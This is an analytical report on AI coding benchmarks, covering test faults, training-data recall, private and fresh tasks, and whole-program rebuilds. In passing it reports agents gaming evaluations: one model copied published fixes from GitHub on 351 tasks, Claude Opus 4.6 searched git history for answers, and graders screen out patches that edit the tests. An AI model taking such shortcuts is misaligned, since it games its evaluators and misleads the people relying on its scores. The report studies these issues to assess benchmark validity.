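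GPT-5.2 used outside knowledge of this kind on the Django task with the `edit_only` parameter, which it passed with the help of remembered release notes. The task was to add an option that lets people use a web form to edit existing records but not add new ones. A programmer could give this option many names, but the hidden tests accept only `edit_only`. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 also noted that the code it was given was probably from just before the parameter was introduced, and predicted that hidden tests would check the new behaviour. It then wrote the option under the remembered name.

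GPT-5.2 still had to write working code rather than recite a patch. It recalled only the name, but without that name the working code would have failed. In ordinary recall, a model that forgets the fix can still work it out, whereas even a skilled programmer can't deduce an arbitrary name.

In a made-up example, two models can each correctly repair 90% of the bugs in a 500-task benchmark, but 80 of the tasks have tests with an unstated requirement. One model memorized all of those requirements in training, so it passes 450 tasks and scores 90%. The other memorized none and never guesses right, so it passes only 90% of the remaining 420 tasks and scores about 76%. The gap of about 14 points comes entirely from memory.

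### A ceiling that later models passed

The figure of 80 tasks is close to what OpenAI found. Its February 2026 audit covered the 138 Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. They judged that 82 of the tasks (59.4%) had serious faults. The tests were too narrow in 35.5% of the 138 tasks and too wide in 18.8%, and another 5.1% had other problems.

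That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If nobody could pass them, the highest possible score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the leading model would have been within three points of the maximum. The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the preceding six months, and on this reading the benchmark's faults explain that slow progress more than any limit of the models does.

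Claude Opus 5 exceeded this ceiling in July 2026, scoring 96.0% averaged over five trials, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. That score is equivalent to solving 480 of the 500 tasks. Even if Opus 5 solved all 418 tasks outside the faulty group, it must also have passed about 62 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers considered extremely difficult or impossible.

Recall is one possible explanation, as in the case of `edit_only`. But OpenAI's reviewers asked whether a test would reject *some* correct solutions, and such a test can still accept others. A capable agent might study how a project names its functions and choose the same name as the original developer, or add several likely names. The reviewers may also have been too strict. Brand and Denain had earlier examined 40 of the 85 tasks that five leading entries all failed, and judged 14 of those 40 invalid. From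 this they estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark was faulty, which would put the ceiling at 90% to 95%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page still gives that estimate, though it now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Opus 5 scores only a point above the highest of these ceilings. Explaining why would require knowing which faulty tasks the model passed and how. Ganhotra (2026) points out in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that OpenAI published its overall findings without the labels for individual tasks, so outsiders can't check.

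### How can a model score 80% when 30% of the tasks are broken?

SWE-bench Pro, OpenAI's recommended replacement for Verified, has longer tasks. In eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. In July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of this benchmark too, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks, AI agents investigated each one by running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each task. The agent-based review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark, and the engineers found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

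If broken tasks were always impossible to pass, no model could have scored much above 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, which is about 587 tasks. By the agents' count, only 531 tasks were sound, so that model must have passed at least 56 broken ones, or at least 105 by the engineers' count.

Some of these passes are easy to explain, because some broken tasks have tests that check only part of what the instructions ask for, so an incomplete fix can pass. The agent-based review put about 30 tasks in this category, and the engineers put about 69 there. Even if the model passed all of them, at least 26 other passes remain by the agents' count and 36 by the engineers'. In those cases the tests were too strict, or the instructions were misleading or incomplete, and the model still produced what the tests required. It may have remembered the requirement, inferred it from the surrounding code or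 been lucky.

A model that resolves an issue may also have looked up the answer. While repairing the benchmark, Dan and colleagues found that one leading model had copied the published fix word for word from GitHub, the website that hosts the projects, on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of them, or about two-thirds. The other 114 passes, nearly 16% of the benchmark, depended on having the answer available. Unlike recall from training, looking up the fix would help even a model that had never seen the project.

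Incomplete fixes may be more common than OpenAI's audit suggests. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, collected 11,041 patches that 30 leading agents had written and that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. They had GPT-5 write additional tests for each task, partly by inventing plausible but wrong patches for the tests to catch. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of the patches (19.8%), and the top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Agents' scores fell by an average of 14.6 points, and by 16.5 points on a sample of 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks, so Pro's harder tasks did not have better tests.

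One Verified task involves the code Django uses to connect to PostgreSQL, a database program. The new version has to pass the user's password through an environment variable, which can hold only text. The reference fix converts the password to text first. The original test uses only the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. Yu and colleagues' extra test uses a password that is not text, and those patches fail it.

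This example also shows why the 19.8% should be interpreted cautiously. A password stored as a number would make those patches fail in real use, so there is a case for calling them wrong. But the issue, at least as Yu and colleagues summarise it, doesn't mention such passwords, so this is arguably another unstated requirement. GPT-5 had access to the reference fix when it wrote the tests, so it could easily turn a detail of that fix into a requirement. Yu and colleagues found that it had done so in 53 of the 500 tasks, and corrected those tests by hand. Excluding these tasks lowers the share of rejected patches to about 15%. Yu and colleagues also manually checked 100 rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes, so most of the rejected patches do seem to have been wrong.

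### What happened when the tasks were repaired

Dan and colleagues' revision of SWE-bench Pro offers the best evidence of what models can do when a task is fair. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, about two-thirds of the benchmark in all, though this doesn't mean that all of those tasks had been unfair. More than half of the repairs were to the grading software for particular tasks, for example to stop it from running thousands of irrelevant tests that could crash.

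Most of the other repairs added to the instructions. The engineers made sure that the instructions stated every behaviour the hidden tests checked, but they didn't explain how the original developer had programmed it. They never altered a test to make it agree with the instructions. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix, then wrote a solution from the edited text. The edit went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests.

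One of the repaired tasks is from Vuls, a program that scans computers for security weaknesses. The agent has to make Vuls list the applications installed on a Mac, using the folder name when an application's own name is unreadable. Agents sensibly reported `Sample.app`, but the test accepts only `Sample`, because the original developer had removed the `.app` ending and nobody had documented it. Every agent failed this task before the repair. Once the instructions mentioned the ending, all five systems that Dan and colleagues compared solved it.

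The best systems solved nearly all of the 642 remaining tasks. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4%, failing only four, and GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9%. Even Haiku 5.5, the weakest system tested, solved 87.2%. Anthropic had reported 79.2% for Opus 5 on the original benchmark. That is about 579 tasks, compared with 638 on the revised version, so removing difficult tasks can't fully explain the rise. Dan and colleagues had also made cheating harder by cutting off the agents' internet access and testing each patch on a fresh copy of the project.

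The results do not rule out recall. All the fixes were public before the models' release, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that blocking the internet does not remove what a model learned in training. But memory seems to have contributed little to the scores of 2025 models, so it probably does not explain most of a 99.4% score. More likely, the strongest agents can now carry out almost any change of this size if someone tells them exactly what the result should do.

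To make the tasks fair, engineers had to write down every behaviour that the tests would check, which meant making some of the decisions a programmer would normally make. A fair automatic test of this kind needs a complete specification, but much of the difficulty in research is producing one. A researcher with a vague suspicion has to decide what to measure and what result would count as an answer before there is anything to implement.

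Forecasters can't learn much about further progress from the revised benchmark either, because the best models have almost no room to improve on it. Dan and colleagues also released 51 harder tasks, chosen largely because several families of models had failed them, but Opus 5 solved 98.0% of those.

### Would the project's maintainers accept the patches?

In real projects, a patch that passes the tests must still satisfy the maintainers who look after the code. In March 2026, METR published a study in which four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers came from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the benchmark's twelve projects. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, and 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch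 or ask for changes.

Maintainers can disagree about what is good enough, so METR mixed in 47 of the original human fixes without telling the reviewers which they were. The reviewers accepted 68% of them, although the projects had merged all 47. METR treated this as the highest rate a model could reasonably achieve and divided each model's result by it, so a 34% acceptance rate would become 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates were still about 24 percentage points below the test scores on average, and METR concluded that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

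Some of the rejected patches did not fix the issue or broke other code, which agrees with what Yu and colleagues found by strengthening the tests. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Untidy code may not matter much in research, because a researcher may run the code for an experiment once and throw it away, whereas scikit-learn's maintainers have to look after a patch for years. But code that does something slightly different from what the researcher intended is worse in an experiment than in a library, because no user will complain and the error may end up in the conclusions.

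METR does not present the result as a limit on what the models can do, because each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors normally revise their work after review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the rejections. The issues were old, the maintainers could not run the projects' usual automated checks, and they may have recognised some of the human fixes.

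There is some evidence that instructions help. FrontierCode, a benchmark by the AI company Cognition, combines hidden tests with criteria for code quality. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 scored 53.4% on the benchmark's main set. The score fell at the highest effort settings because the model made unrequested improvements to the code, and a short instruction to stay within the task recovered most of the loss. The 53.4% is still far below the model's 96.0% on SWE-bench Verified, but the tasks differ, so the gap can't be attributed to code quality alone.

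A rejected patch can also save time. METR's *Research Update* (August 2025), an earlier and much smaller study, evaluated Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two open-source projects. The model passed the tests in 38% of its runs. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the patches and found none that a maintainer could merge unchanged. They estimated that the four that had passed the tests needed an average of 26 more minutes of work, on tasks that had taken people 1.3 hours on average. These are rough estimates for four patches, but they suggest that a patch can contain most of the necessary work even if it can't be merged.

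METR's maintainers found less wrong with the tests than OpenAI's reviewers did. They reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch for only one of those issues. Differences in method help reconcile the two results. OpenAI chose tasks that its model had trouble with, where faulty tests should be most common, and counted any test that could reject a correct solution. METR counted only actual rejections of correct solutions, in a small, non-random set of patches.

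Estimated time horizons depend heavily on how solutions are judged. Using the benchmark's tests, METR estimated that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a 50% chance of success on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes. Using the maintainers' decisions, it estimated about 8 minutes. Both are extrapolations, because so few SWE-bench tasks are very short or very long, but METR considers the large difference between them robust. It is much less sure about the rate of improvement. Across all five models, the maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores. When METR kept only the four models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. That is too uncertain to show whether the gap between the two scores is widening or closing.

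## Do private code and newer issues remove the problem?

Benchmark makers can keep fixes out of a model's training data in two main ways, by using code that was never public or by using issues reported after training ended.

### Buying code from startups

SWE-bench Pro includes a set of tasks from private code. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, divided its 1,865 tasks into three sets. Their employer, the data company Scale AI, treats each set differently:

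| Set | Tasks | Projects | Source of the code | What Scale AI publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 | Public projects with copyleft licences | Tasks and scores |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 | Other public projects with copyleft licences | Neither |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 | Startups' private code | Scores only |

The audits and repairs described above all concerned the public set.

A copyleft licence requires anyone who distributes a modified version of the code to share it on the same terms. Deng and colleagues expected AI companies to keep copyleft code out of their training data for legal reasons. This protection seems weak, since OpenAI found some signs of recall on SWE-bench Pro too, and agents with internet access can still find the fixes on GitHub. Only the commercial set uses private code, which Scale AI bought from the startups.

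The tasks are larger than those in SWE-bench Verified, where 161 of the 500 tasks require changing only one or two lines. Deng and colleagues left out very small changes, and the average reference fix changes 107 lines across four files. They made each task from two consecutive versions of a project. The new tests in the later version became the hidden tests, and the other changes became the reference fix.

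Many of these changes had no clear issue attached, so people wrote the instructions. In one task, the agent has to make Open Library, an online book catalogue, look up a book on Google Books when Amazon has no record of it. The instructions name the function to write, `stage_from_google_books`, and require the agent to skip a book if Google returns more than one match. When Deng and colleagues removed the lists of requirements and names from the instructions, GPT-5's score on the public set fell from 25.9% to 8.4%.

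### How far do scores fall on private code?

Comparing the public and commercial scores takes care because Scale AI has changed its test conditions over time. In September 2026, Morph, a company that sells coding tools, copied both leaderboards into one table, in which Claude Sonnet 4 drops from 42.7% on public code to 9.1% on commercial code. But according to Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, the public run had no cost limit and allowed 250 turns. With a limit of 50 turns and two dollars per task, Sonnet 4 scored 17.6% on the public set. The commercial run appears to have had similar limits, so the real drop is closer to 8 points than 34.

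These are the fairest pairs available. The first three models ran under the tight limits, and the last four used a newer agent program on both sets.

| Model | Public | Commercial | Fall in points | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 | 22% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 | 9% |
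| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 | 16% |
| Muse Spark | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 | 19% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 | 27% |

The commercial scores show that models can solve many tasks without recall. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 solved about 142 of the 276 tasks, in code it had almost certainly never seen. The strongest models of late 2026 have no commercial scores, but they would probably do better.

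### Lost recall or harder tasks?

The commercial tasks may be harder than the public ones, so the fall isn't necessarily the part of the public score that came from memory. Even within the public set, difficulty varies a lot between projects. On some projects every model scored below 10%, while on others some models scored above 50%. Eighteen startups' codebases could easily be harder than eleven public projects because of their languages, documentation or the kind of changes their engineers made. Deng and colleagues published their breakdown by language, project and size of fix for the public set only, to avoid leaking the commercial tasks.

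With 276 tasks, a commercial score has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, so the fall for Claude Opus 4.6 could be due to chance.

Faulty tests complicate the comparison further. If a public task has an unstated requirement, a model may pass by remembering it, as GPT-5.2 did with `edit_only`. On a commercial task with the same kind of fault, the model has to infer or guess the requirement. Its score then falls because it can't rely on recall, but the lower score still understates how well it can program.

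A matched comparison would pair public and private tasks by language, size of fix and quality of tests, then run the same agent on both sets with the same budget. It would also need a baseline from people with no memory of either set, such as engineers who had never worked on any of the projects. Suppose these engineers solved 80% of the public tasks and 72% of the private ones in a fixed time, a relative fall of 10%. If a model fell from 60% to 48%, a relative fall of 20%, then roughly half of its fall would come from harder tasks and the rest from lost recall or familiarity.

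Scale AI already has held-out tasks that could serve as part of such a comparison. They mirror the public tasks and also come from copyleft projects, but nobody outside the company has seen them. A much higher score on the public set than on the held-out set would suggest that a model had learned from the published benchmark. A further drop on the commercial set would then reflect unfamiliar code, harder tasks or both. But Scale Labs does not plan to publish held-out scores on its leaderboards.

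Private code also doesn't help if the answer is in the test environment. A project's code is usually kept with its git history, a record of every change. SWE-bench Pro's test environments included changes made after the task's starting point, so an agent could search the history for the fix. Morph describes a report from March 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6 did this on 21% of a sample of 100 tasks. In *DeepSWE*, a talk about a rival benchmark, Shi (2026) reported that Opus 4.6 tried this in 25% of the runs his team examined, and that GPT models never did. If the commercial tasks had the same flaw, this could be one reason Opus 4.6 lost so little on private code. Outsiders can't tell, because Scale AI has not published which version of the agent program produced each score.

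### DeepSWE uses new tasks in public projects

According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, an article on recent benchmarks, DeepSWE draws its examples from private code. However, Shi, who works at Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, says that engineers wrote all 113 tasks from scratch for 91 open-source projects in TypeScript, JavaScript, Python, Rust and Go. Many of these engineers maintain the projects or contribute heavily to them. Their solutions were also new, and Epoch AI notes that the engineers never submitted them to the projects.

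Somebody could still have made a similar change independently. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), Datacurve's post about a revised version of the benchmark, reports that a search of the projects for changes resembling the tasks had found none as of 5 June 2026.

DeepSWE's tasks also require more work than SWE-bench Pro's, with less guidance. The instructions are about half as long, but the reference solutions average 668 lines, which Shi puts at roughly five times the size of SWE-bench Pro's. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 led with 70%. GPT-5.4 scored 52%, close to its 59.1% on SWE-bench Pro's public set, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 12%, compared with 46.1%. Gemini may have relied more on recall on SWE-bench Pro, or it may be worse at long tasks with short instructions. DeepSWE changes both the opportunity for recall and the kind of task, so the scores can't separate these explanations.

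### Issues from after training ended

The other approach is to test models on new issues from public projects. Programmers report and fix these every day, and a model whose training ended in December cannot have memorized a fix made the following February.

*SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025) introduced SWE-bench-Live, which automates the collection of such tasks. Its first release had 1,319 tasks from 93 Python projects, using issues created between January 2024 and April 2025, with monthly additions planned. In CACM's *Benchmarks for AI in Software Engineering*, Satish Chandra, a software engineer at Google, pointed out that models did far worse on these tasks than on the original SWE-bench, which he took as a sign of possible contamination. But most of the projects are different too, so this comparison has the same weakness as the one with commercial code.

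SWE-rebench works similarly and compares the dates of its tasks with each model's release date. It collects issues together with the pull requests that fixed them, filters them for quality and difficulty, and checks that the tests run reliably. If a model came out after some of the tasks were created, the leaderboard marks its score as potentially contaminated. SWE-rebench runs every model itself, mostly with the same simple agent program, and averages several attempts because an agent's results vary from run to run. It also turns off web search in the commercial coding agents that allow it, because an agent could otherwise find a new fix on GitHub.

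For February 2026, the leaderboard has 57 tasks from 46 projects. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, solved 64.4% of them. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, solved 62.8%, so the model that came out after the tasks had no advantage. The same is true of two models from the Chinese developer Zhipu. GLM-5, which was on the leaderboard by mid-February, scored 62.8%, and GLM-5.1, which joined in April, scored 62.7%.

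These pairs are weaker evidence against recall than they seem. Companies stop collecting training data some time before they release a model, so GPT-5.4 may not have been trained on the February fixes either. The release date is a cautious cut-off, so the scores of models released before the fixes are trustworthy, but models released after them aren't necessarily contaminated.

Scores on new issues also vary widely by month. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 65.3% on SWE-rebench's February tasks but only 51.7% on 48 tasks from January, the news site AI-Radar (2026) reported. The tasks were different, and between the two months' tests SWE-rebench's developers had also removed a limit of 80 steps and started telling agents some of the function names that the tests required. Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified. Someone who attributed its lower scores on new issues to not being able to recall the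 solutions would estimate the effect at 29.1 points from the January tasks and 15.5 from the February ones.

### Fresh tasks go stale

Whether a task is new to a model depends on when the model's training data was collected. SWE-bench-Live's first tasks were new to a model whose training ended in 2023, but a model trained on a 2026 copy of GitHub may have seen every fix. DeepSWE has the same problem because its tasks and tests have been publicly available on Datacurve's *DeepSWE* (2026) dataset page since late May 2026. The highest score on LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* leaderboard is 79.0%, which Meta reported for its Muse Wonder Full model in October. There is no sign that the model had learned the answers, but the date alone can't rule it out, as it could for a model released in April.

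Later models may have memorized tasks that stay in a benchmark. Replacing the tasks solves this problem but makes it harder for forecasters to compare models over several years, because a rising score may only mean that the new batch is easier. Running the old models again on each new batch would help, but SWE-rebench has no February scores for Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and many other older models. Larger batches would at least reduce the effect of luck. With 57 tasks, the choice of issues alone gives a score a margin of error of about 12 points either way. AI-Radar's *SWE-rebench Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the next update had 110 tasks from March to May.

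A new issue may also come from an old project. One of SWE-rebench's two hardest tasks in November 2025 was from SymPy, an algebra library that supplied 386 of the original SWE-bench tasks (Willison, 2026, *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*). A model can't have memorized the new fix, but it may well have learned the names of SymPy's functions and which file contains its equation solver, as the file-guessing test by Liang and colleagues suggests. This knowledge evidently didn't make the SymPy task easy, but it could save an agent much of the search on other tasks.

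Only private code fully removes the advantage of already knowing a project, but SWE-rebench and DeepSWE limit it. They take only one or two tasks from most projects, so knowing one project well adds little to the total score.

### Secret tasks are hard to check

Public tasks let outsiders find mistakes. *Auditing DeepSWE* ran the reference solution for every DeepSWE task through that task's own tests, in under an hour and for less than a dollar. All 113 failed at first because of a fault in the audit's own set-up. Stanford AIMS Lab's *DeepSWE* page also offers over 36,000 results on individual tasks, so other researchers can study which tasks separate strong models from weak ones.

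Nobody outside Scale AI can do this for the commercial set. Its tasks came from the same workflow as the public ones. Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded about two-thirds of the public tasks, so many of the commercial tasks may need repairs too. Muse Spark 1.1's score of 51.5% is therefore hard to interpret, because the tasks it failed may have been too difficult, or many of them may have had faulty tests.

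Private tasks also become less secret each time someone uses them. To test a model that runs only on its developer's servers, an evaluator has to send the instructions and much of the code to that developer. The evaluator can withhold the hidden tests and the reference fix, but the model's reply may contain a correct fix. A contract can forbid the developer to train on this material, but outsiders have to trust that everyone complies. Evaluators can avoid the risk by running a model on their own machines, but the leading companies don't release their best models for others to run themselves.

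Private codebases are also hard to obtain, which keeps the samples small, and scores on them are hard to reproduce. Outsiders can at least rerun a public test when results disagree. GPT-5.2 Codex scored 56.4% on SWE-bench Pro with OpenAI's agent program, according to Morph, but 41.0% with Scale AI's. If two companies reported such different scores on private tasks, readers would have no way to find out why.

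Newer issues offer a reasonable compromise, because a model can't have trained on fixes written after its training ended. SWE-rebench can publish links to the fixes for anyone to inspect, and the tasks remain a fair test for every existing model. An evaluator with private tasks could get some of the same benefit by publishing each batch after retiring it, if the code's owner agreed.

### Someone has already solved every task

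All of these benchmarks exclude problems that nobody has solved, because their makers need a known solution to check that the tests work. For the commercial tasks, the solution is the next version of a startup's code. SWE-rebench uses the pull request that fixed the issue, and DeepSWE uses a solution written for the benchmark.

The known solutions also tend to use ordinary methods. One DeepSWE task concerns ABS, a small programming language where programmers can select part of a list by giving a start and an end. The agent has to add a third number, the step, which lets them take every second item, for example. No model could have seen this change to ABS, but Python has had the same feature for decades, with the same notation, and its documentation explains what should happen in the awkward cases. The task is still interpolation because the agent is fitting a familiar idea into an unfamiliar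 program, even though that can take hundreds of lines and a lot of care.

That skill is worth measuring for a forecast of AI research, because an AI company's own code is private and much of the work on it requires that skill. For this purpose, the commercial scores are more informative than SWE-bench Verified scores. They are much weaker evidence of whether a model can produce new derivations, which the startups' engineers probably seldom needed for the code changes their businesses required.

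## Do newly written tasks and whole-program rebuilds require new ideas?

Some benchmark makers have responded to leaked and easy tasks by writing harder ones from scratch, and others by asking agents to build entire programs. Some of these tasks would take a person weeks, and the best models still fail many of them. But a task can be new, long and difficult and still need only methods that anyone can look up, so these failures don't necessarily show that the models lack originality.

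### Requests from engineers who know the code

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), released in November 2026, has 100 tasks from 87 projects. Freelance engineers from the company Toptal wrote the tasks for projects they knew well. They describe each change the way a senior colleague might, saying what it should achieve but not how to program it. The median request is 148 words long, and the median solution changes 471 lines.

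The engineer also writes a reference solution, which the agent can't read and which never goes to the public project. Toptal keeps 76 of the 100 tasks private. The agent works offline and can't see later changes in the project's history, where some agents found answers on SWE-bench Pro.

Each task has its own list of weighted criteria, usually about ten, and a solution earns credit for the ones it meets. Some criteria are blockers, which cap the score of any solution that fails them. For example, a solution that would have earned 0.85 might get only 0.60 because it lacks an essential property. Fourteen tasks also have gates, which are requirements such as leaving the project's own tests untouched, and a solution that fails one scores zero.

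The graders are tested too. Each must give full marks to the reference solution and zero to both the original code and a change that only adds comments. Nearly half of the tasks also include control patches, whose correct verdicts are known in advance. In 35 tasks the grader must accept a correct solution that differs from the reference, and in 30 it must reject a cheat, such as a patch that edits the tests. Using a correct alternative solution as a control would have exposed the Pylint test that rejected any solution without a function called `get_annotation`.

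Vrdoljak and colleagues ran seven models five times on each task. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Claude Fable 5.1 followed with 46.5%, and the other four scored between 32% and 40%. These averages include partial credit, so they look higher than the pass rates of other benchmarks. Opus 5.5 earned full credit in only 26.6% of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in 23.4%.

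### Choosing tasks because models fail them

The scores also depend on Toptal's choice of tasks, because it selected the final 100 for being difficult for current models. Suppose a model can solve 340 of 400 candidate tasks, or 85%. If the benchmark maker keeps the 60 tasks it failed and 40 that it solved, the same model scores 40%. The 67.3% is therefore weak evidence of what share of ordinary change requests Opus 5.5 could handle.

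Selection can also exaggerate the differences between models. On the revised DeepSWE, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both scored about 72%, within 0.9 points of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, the same four models' scores span 34.8 points. Vrdoljak and colleagues attribute this to the design of the tasks and the grading. They may be right, but removing tasks that every model can solve would also widen the gaps. The engineers tried out their tasks on Claude Opus 5, so if its failures influenced which tasks were chosen, the benchmark may contain a disproportionate number that are hard for Claude models.

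Selecting tasks that models fail can also bring in tasks with faulty tests, as OpenAI found when it audited the Verified tasks that o3 kept failing. The control patches make this less likely on ExpertCrowd-SWE, but only about half of its tasks have them.

A low score on these tasks isn't evidence that they need new ideas. The instructions to the engineers list four acceptable sources of difficulty: connecting several parts of a program, balancing real trade-offs, discovering a project's unwritten conventions, and making early decisions that affect later steps. All four require careful reasoning, but an agent can handle each with published methods. In the task with the lowest scores, the agent must make a compiler called CirC produce SystemVerilog, a language for describing computer chips. Each of the seven models averaged between 2.3% and 2.7%. Yet SystemVerilog is thoroughly documented,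 and all compilers translate one formal language into another.

### Explaining, testing and tidying code

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) has 284 tasks in which agents answer questions about a codebase, write tests for it or reorganise it without changing what it does. None of the tasks are bug fixes. Engineers wrote new instructions for every task, often making them deliberately vague, and a list of yes-or-no criteria that a language model uses for grading.

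Some of the questions require small experiments. In one, users of SimpleLogin, a service that forwards email, report that replies sometimes reach the wrong person. The agent has to explain why and demonstrate it on the running software. GPT-5.4 created two contacts with the same reply address, sent four replies and recorded where each one went. The experiment was sensible and reproduced the fault. But GPT-5.4 failed because it never tested what happens when no contact matches the address, which the criteria also required.

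GPT-5.4 was asked to write a test for a function that processes incoming mail. It chose a case where all the messages had already been seen, so the function should have done nothing. The test therefore still passed when the benchmark software replaced the function with one that does nothing. A researcher makes the same mistake by running an experiment that would give the same result whether or not the hypothesis is true. Avoiding this mistake takes judgement that a bug-fixing score barely measures, but the principle that a test should fail when the code is broken is in any introduction to testing.

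GPT-5.4 had the best overall score in May 2026, at 43.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 41.9%. On the reorganisation tasks, every model would have passed 60% to 80% on the automatic tests alone, but the written criteria lowered pass rates by roughly 15 to 40 points. Agents often added the new code and left the old version beside it, which the tests could not detect.

The original changes behind the test-writing and reorganisation tasks are public, so Raghavendra and colleagues compared the agents' successful solutions with them. They found very little similarity and no clear sign of memorisation. This makes word-for-word recall unlikely, though the comparison has the same limitation as the one in *DDBench*.

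### Rebuilding a program without its source

MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, measures how large a software project an AI system can complete alone. The agent gets a working program that it can run but not open, along with the documentation and some sample tests. It has to write a new program that produces exactly the same output. Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests so that an agent can't pass by storing the expected answers. It scores the new program on a system without the original.

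The 25 programs range from small Unix utilities to interpreters for programming languages. One, gotree, is a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251, while an engineer without AI would need an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, failing only one on an obscure command for editing dates. On one of the largest programs, a single attempt lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the hardest programs would take a human weeks to months.

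The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported that Opus 4.7 led with 56% when the benchmark was released in June 2026, but that every model failed to rebuild the most complex programs. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes the benchmark's makers as saying that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and could rebuild only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

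Scores were far lower on *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026), a similar benchmark of 200 programs with a median of 8,635 lines. They include SQLite, a widely used database, and FFmpeg, which converts video. The agent again gets the documentation and a program it can run but not read. However, it sees none of the tests. At the launch in May 2026, none of the nine models fully rebuilt any program. Opus 4.7 came closest, passing at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the programs. Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks #2* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 became the first model to solve a task a week later.

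### Why did models score zero on ProgramBench?

Part of the reason is simply how many tests an agent has to pass. The median program has 770. If an agent had a 99.5% chance of passing each one, independently of the others, it would pass all 770 only about 2% of the time:

$$0.995^{770} \approx 0.02$$

At 99.9% per test, it would succeed about 46% of the time. These figures are only illustrative because real errors tend to cluster, but they show how a model can be close to a working program and still score zero.

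The blog post *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* argues that the benchmark can't be solved, partly because agents never see the tests. Yang and colleagues maintain that the tests are fair, since an agent can discover any behaviour the tests check by running the original program. Their audit found no test that used an undocumented option. Both sides have a point, because an agent could in principle find the right output for any input but can't know which of the countless possible inputs the tests will use.

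MirrorCode's sample tests make this much easier, since an agent can see its mistakes and keep working until the tests pass. On ProgramBench, Opus 4.7 cost an average of $3.81 per program, and in 98% of all runs the agent submitted its work before reaching the time or step limit. The agents seem to have stopped because they judged their work complete. The two benchmarks use different programs, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but the lack of feedback on ProgramBench probably explains much of the difference.

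Rebuilding a program exercises some skills that matter in research. The agent has to guess what the program does, choose an input that could prove the guess wrong, and then revise its ideas. Among the models that Yang and colleagues studied closely, four spent 23% to 34% of their actions examining the original program in this way. But running the program gives an exact result immediately and takes little compute. Apte had to train models on billions of tokens to find out whether the new weight-decay rule worked, and the result was still open to dispute.

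The agent also has to plan the new program's structure, which could leave room for original design, but the tests don't require it. Among solutions that passed at least 75% of the tests, the median length was 1,173 lines of code, compared with 3,068 for the originals, and 60% put all their code in one to three files.

### Building from a written specification

*E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, gives the agent an empty folder and a specification, typically about 17,000 characters long, so the agent doesn't need to investigate an existing program. It must produce a complete project that passes every hidden test. The 186 tasks are based on public projects with a median of 7,360 lines. The 13 models tested scored between 11.7% and 67.7%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 65.3% and GPT-5.6 Sol with 61.2%.

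| | MirrorCode | ProgramBench | E2E-SWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 25 programs | 200 programs | 186 projects |
| Size of the originals | About 16,000 lines for gotree | Median 8,635 lines | Median 7,360 lines |
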